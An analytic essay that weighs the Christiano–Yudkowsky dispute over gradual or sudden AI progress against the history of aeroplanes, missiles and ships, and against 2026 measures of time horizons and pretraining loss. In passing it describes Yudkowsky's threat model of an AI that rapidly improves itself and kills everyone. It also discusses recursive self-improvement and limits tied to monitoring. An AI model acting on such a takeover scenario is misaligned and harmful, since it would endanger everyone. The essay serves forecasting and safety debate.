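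Christiano expected that before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, it would visibly transform the economy. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with the usual 3 or 4. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI rapidly improved itself and killed everyone. Christiano gave about a 30 per cent chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and 10 to 20 per cent to something as extreme as Yudkowsky's scenario.

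### A slightly worse aeroplane

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a useful thing is usually easier to make. If many people want the thing, somebody will make the worse version first and get much of the benefit. He thought the Wright Flyer fitted this pattern because aeroplanes had to improve enormously before they mattered, and flying became an industry as they improved. He also thought so few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903 because the first ones were worth so little.

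Yudkowsky replied that the Wrights had built earlier prototypes, but not ones that "flew but 80% slower". The physics of lift supports him. A wing's lift is

L = ½·ρ·v²·S·C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C_L a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. At a fifth of the speed, the same wing gives a twenty-fifth of the lift. The Flyer flew at about 34 miles an hour, and a copy moving through the air at 7 would have stayed on the ground.

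Less capable aircraft of other kinds preceded the Wright Flyer, however. Gliders had carried people without engines, and Langley's models had flown under power without people. The Flyer carried a person under power, but its longest flight was 852 feet, and nobody bought an aeroplane for military use until more than five years later. The ability to fly therefore arrived fairly suddenly, but aeroplanes became useful gradually, which supports Christiano's argument because that argument is about usefulness.

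Yudkowsky argues more broadly that a machine with 95 per cent of the necessary technology may have far less than 10 per cent of the effect. Langley's piloted Aerodrome, which never flew despite having a far better engine than the Wrights' machine, is a good example, although Yudkowsky didn't use it. But the Wrights' Flyer, which did fly, was not powerful enough to threaten anyone. For Yudkowsky's argument to hold, AI has to be more like the nuclear bomb, which is Korzekwa's clearest exception to the pattern of feeble first versions.

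### Physics or a base rate

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to using such patterns at all. Physics determines what a first version can do, he argued, regardless of what people consider a large impact. Suppose an alien had told somebody in 1800 that new physics would one day produce a bomb able to destroy a city. That person should have estimated the bomb's power from whatever physics they could work out, and would have learned almost nothing from the weakness of the first steam engine. Similarly, someone standing in a bookshop has no reason to doubt that it sells books just because most shops don't.

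Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, preferred to start from a base rate and adjust it. If one past technology in twenty had an immediate large effect, the estimate for a new one should start at about 5 per cent. Shah compared this to guessing whether a stranger keeps a fake skeleton at home. She probably doesn't, but the chance rises sharply if she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Entirely new physics would similarly raise the estimate for a technology. Shah saw nothing comparable in AI, because he had no reason to think human brains were fundamentally different in kind from artificial neural networks.

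Shah also gave two reasons for an estimate well below Sempere's 24 per cent. First, AI research was about sixty years old, so the easiest discoveries had probably been made. Second, a jump near human ability is a more specific event than a jump at any point in a technology's history. The second reason is a good one, because at the rate of 0.1 per cent a year that both Grace and Sempere reached, a given measure has about a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in a decade.

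New physics is a less reliable sign of a jump than Shah assumed. Of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large robust jumps, only nuclear weapons and the ceramic superconductor depended on newly discovered physics. Most of the others were jumps in size, height or speed, and few mattered much outside their own field. The lack of new physics is therefore better evidence against a jump in overall importance than against a jump in one measure.

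Bensinger's method works well when somebody knows the relevant equation. The range formula for ballistic missiles predicts the speed of an ocean-crossing missile far more accurately than the trend in aircraft speeds does. The builders of early aeroplanes had no comparable way to calculate how useful flying would be, and AI forecasters have no equation for calculating a model's effect on the world from its design. Without such an equation, it is hard to avoid using base rates, even though they are a poor substitute.

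The choice of past cases then matters a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the problem "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with analogies that suit it. Yudkowsky's cases included the Wright brothers, nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the evolution of humans from apes. Christiano's included the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, computers and ships. Some of these cases also support the other side. AI Impacts found one of its largest jumps in a ship, the *Great Eastern*, and the aeroplane needed decades of gradual improvement before it carried paying passengers across an ocean.

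### Crowded fields

Christiano expected jumps mainly where few people were working, because researchers in a well-funded field soon find the easy improvements and nobody can get far ahead. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go, was an awkward case for this view. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Christiano put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five years, which AI Impacts' method counts as a jump of 11 years. After he allowed for better hardware and inflated ratings, his best guess was a jump of about ten years, just enough to count as a discontinuity.

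He attributed the jump to a lack of earlier effort, since mostly individual programmers had worked on the problem before DeepMind put a large team on it. Yudkowsky replied that companies were already spending billions on better software at the time, and that the AI that matters most might also come from a neglected area of a rich industry.

The history of transport gives Christiano some support, since steamship companies' competition for the Blue Riband produced only one small jump. But aeroplanes still broke the Atlantic record despite this competition. The missile of 1957 then broke it by a huge margin, even though governments had spent heavily on both aircraft and rockets. Heavy investment seems to make a technology improve more steadily, but another technology can still suddenly overtake it.

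One commenter pointed out that whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. An analyst who knows the outcome can choose a definition to suit either theory.

Christiano accepted that newcomers often overtake established technologies, but he expected a newcomer to start out worse, so that people would see it catching up. This describes the Atlantic crossing reasonably well, since the *Daily Mail* offered a prize for it six years before anyone won, but it fits the Soviet missile poorly, because the government developed it in secret. AI companies also keep their strongest models and much of their data private, so outsiders may see a jump where a company's own staff saw steady progress.

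### A requirement like range

Yudkowsky's strongest reason for expecting a jump is that AI may have to pass a threshold. He compared it to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces m times as many in the next. If m is 0.999, a single neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − m), or 1,000 neutrons, and the reaction dies out. If m is just 0.002 higher, at 1.001, the reaction runs away, and the number of neutrons per generation grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. He thinks an AI that improves AI could pass a similar point.

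Christiano replied that an AI that was mediocre at improving AI would come before one that was great at it. This fits the reactor analogy, since a reactor's multiplication factor also passes through 0.9 and 0.99 before reaching 1. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long AI would stay just below the threshold, which Yudkowsky thought might be days, and whether it would be useful enough during that time for people to notice.

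He also cited the evolution of humans, whose brains are built much like chimpanzees' but who have affected the world far more. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful. AI Impacts' results fit this answer fairly well, since large jumps were common in single features of products but absent from measures of the products' performance.

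The threshold for the first nonstop Atlantic flight was range. AI may have a similar threshold in the length of task it can finish without help. A model can write a program much faster than a person, but that speed is of limited use on a month-long project if the model goes wrong after a day. Once it can complete the whole project, people suddenly get the full benefit of its speed.

People can lower such a requirement by dividing the work. The flying boat that crossed the Atlantic in stages needed less range than Alcock and Brown's aeroplane, but took longer to cross than a liner. An engineer who checks a model's work every few hours makes a similar trade, getting some of the benefit early but losing much of the speed.

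Driverless cars are a partial test of this disagreement. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that a car able to handle 99 per cent of road situations was almost worthless economically, although it could earn money in a new city built and fenced for the purpose. Waymo took the less drastic approach of limiting its taxis to cities where they worked well. Its service grew gradually, which supports Christiano's view, but a car can operate in one suburb, whereas an aeroplane can't serve an ocean route until it can fly the whole way.

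### Dating a milestone from task lengths

People also often date AI milestones by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. In January 2026 the best model measured by the testing organisation METR, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a time horizon of just under 20 hours for the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes raising this to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, and gives a 60 per cent chance that the figure will be between 15 and 40 hours.

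By early March, Cotra already thought the forecast looked too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. But METR had few tasks that long, and had guessed rather than measured how long many of them would take people. Its 95 per cent range for the model was 5.3 to 66 hours.

The table below shows when the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours, counting from the model's release in February 2026. It uses the long-run doubling time of 207 days and the more recent one of about three and a half months.

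| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Date at the slower rate | Date at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | December 2028 | July 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | November 2026 | June 2026 |

Uncertainty about this one model's horizon moves the date by about a year at the faster rate and two at the slower. Transport forecasters rarely have this problem, because anyone can measure how far an aeroplane has flown. Measurement also gets harder as models improve and exhaust the supply of hard tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

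The faster doubling time is close to the three months of the Wrights' distance records. Their pace ended when fuel replaced control as the main limit. Some observers expected AI's fast pace to end similarly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards, took up a large share of computing.

Forecasters have also tried to date a more important milestone, AI that can do AI research by itself. A simple eight-parameter model from February 2026, included in METR's *Notes*, predicted 99 per cent automation of AI research and development in about 2032. In November, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a simple extrapolation in which full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that keeps building better AI, might be less than a year away. Mowshowitz relied on METR's estimate of how much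 AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and he placed that speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in "AI 2027". He acknowledged that the estimate could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

Faster research changes k, the improvement rate in the time-to-threshold formula, and an error in k affects the estimate of the whole wait. The threshold for AI is also much vaguer than the width of an ocean. Full recursive self-improvement and 99 per cent automation of research are slightly different milestones, so the two dates are only roughly comparable.

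### A sudden change in pretraining loss

Another measure, pretraining loss, began to change at a different rate in 2026. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when it gives the correct piece a higher probability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction is the source of most progress in AI. He published the company's own figures to support the case for tracking loss.

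Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, which measure how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predict text from OpenAI's own code. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

A sevenfold change is large, but transport records contain similar ones.

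| Measure and date of change | Gain per year before | Gain per year after | Ratio | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official air speed, 1955 | 16 mph | 129 mph | 8 | 11 mph a year from 1965 to 1976, then nothing |
| Land speed, 1964 | 1.8 mph | 164 mph | 91 | 5 mph a year from 1965 to 1997 |
| Atlantic crossing speed, 1919 | 0.22 knots | 7 knots | 32 | Still rising in the 1970s |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2026 | 0.022 | 0.156 | 7 | Not yet known |

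The size of a change in pace did not predict how long the new pace would last. After the largest change, in land speed, the new pace lasted thirteen months, while air speed kept its faster pace for about ten years. By November 2026, nine months had passed since the change in OpenAI's loss.

It may also have been a recovery from a slow period. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, a model released around March 2026 then incorporated two years of accumulated research at once, and larger training runs soon followed.

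A rough calculation shows that this is possible. Loss fell by 0.022 a year, or about 0.08 in total, in the three and a half years before the change. If nearly all of that came before a two-year stall, the earlier pace was about 0.05 a year, and the stall left loss about 0.10 higher than it would otherwise have been. The new pace would make up that difference in eight months. Jet cars similarly brought the land speed record back to roughly its long-run trend after 16 years without a new record. If gw is right, the fall in loss should soon slow to roughly its pace before the stall, but it need not slow if AI's contribution to research is the main cause.

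Other measures of AI ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of overall capability, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, stayed on trend. METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer written answers.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Similarly, airliners kept getting safer after they stopped getting faster.

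The capability measures had sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures by fitting several curves to each and checking how well they predicted later data. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. The jet car, also a new kind of machine, similarly changed how fast the land speed record rose.

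### Research by AI, and drag

AI systems already do some AI research, whereas aeroplanes contributed almost nothing to the design of better aeroplanes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI's contribution speeds up progress at one company. As Mowshowitz summarises it, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought work done by AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

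Suppose that each doubling of an AI's ability takes r times as long as the one before. If the first takes D months, all later doublings together with it take

T = D/(1 − r)

when r is below 1. Christiano used doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months as an example of smooth acceleration. There r is 0.5, and the whole infinite series would be over in 24 months. If r is 0.9, it takes ten years. If r is 1, growth is an ordinary exponential and the series never ends. Progress without any jump can therefore still be extremely fast, which makes the distinction between gradual and sudden less reassuring than it sounds.

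No real quantity doubles infinitely often. The hyperbola fitted to the Royal Navy's warships also sped up smoothly, and it implied an infinitely large ship in 1869. A single twofold change of pace is too little evidence to estimate r for AI. Faster research lowers r, but r rises if the remaining improvements are harder to find.

That second effect is particularly strong for vehicles. At a given altitude, doubling an aircraft's speed takes roughly eight times the power, and its passengers have to pay for the fuel. A computer program has no drag, and a company can copy a finished model at almost no cost. But training better models takes chips, electricity and time for experiments, which could limit AI research even if the AI itself thinks very quickly. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which minds running a million times as fast as ours design the next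 computer chip.

According to Mowshowitz, METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. This is some evidence that acceleration will continue for the next year or so, but weaker evidence for longer periods. The air-speed record rose faster than ever in the decade before 1965, then almost stopped rising.

People may also choose to stop. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, although engineers already knew how to build the aircraft. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures for this purpose but considers loss inadequate on its own. If companies kept to such limits, the date of the next milestone would depend on progress in monitoring,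 which loss curves don't measure.
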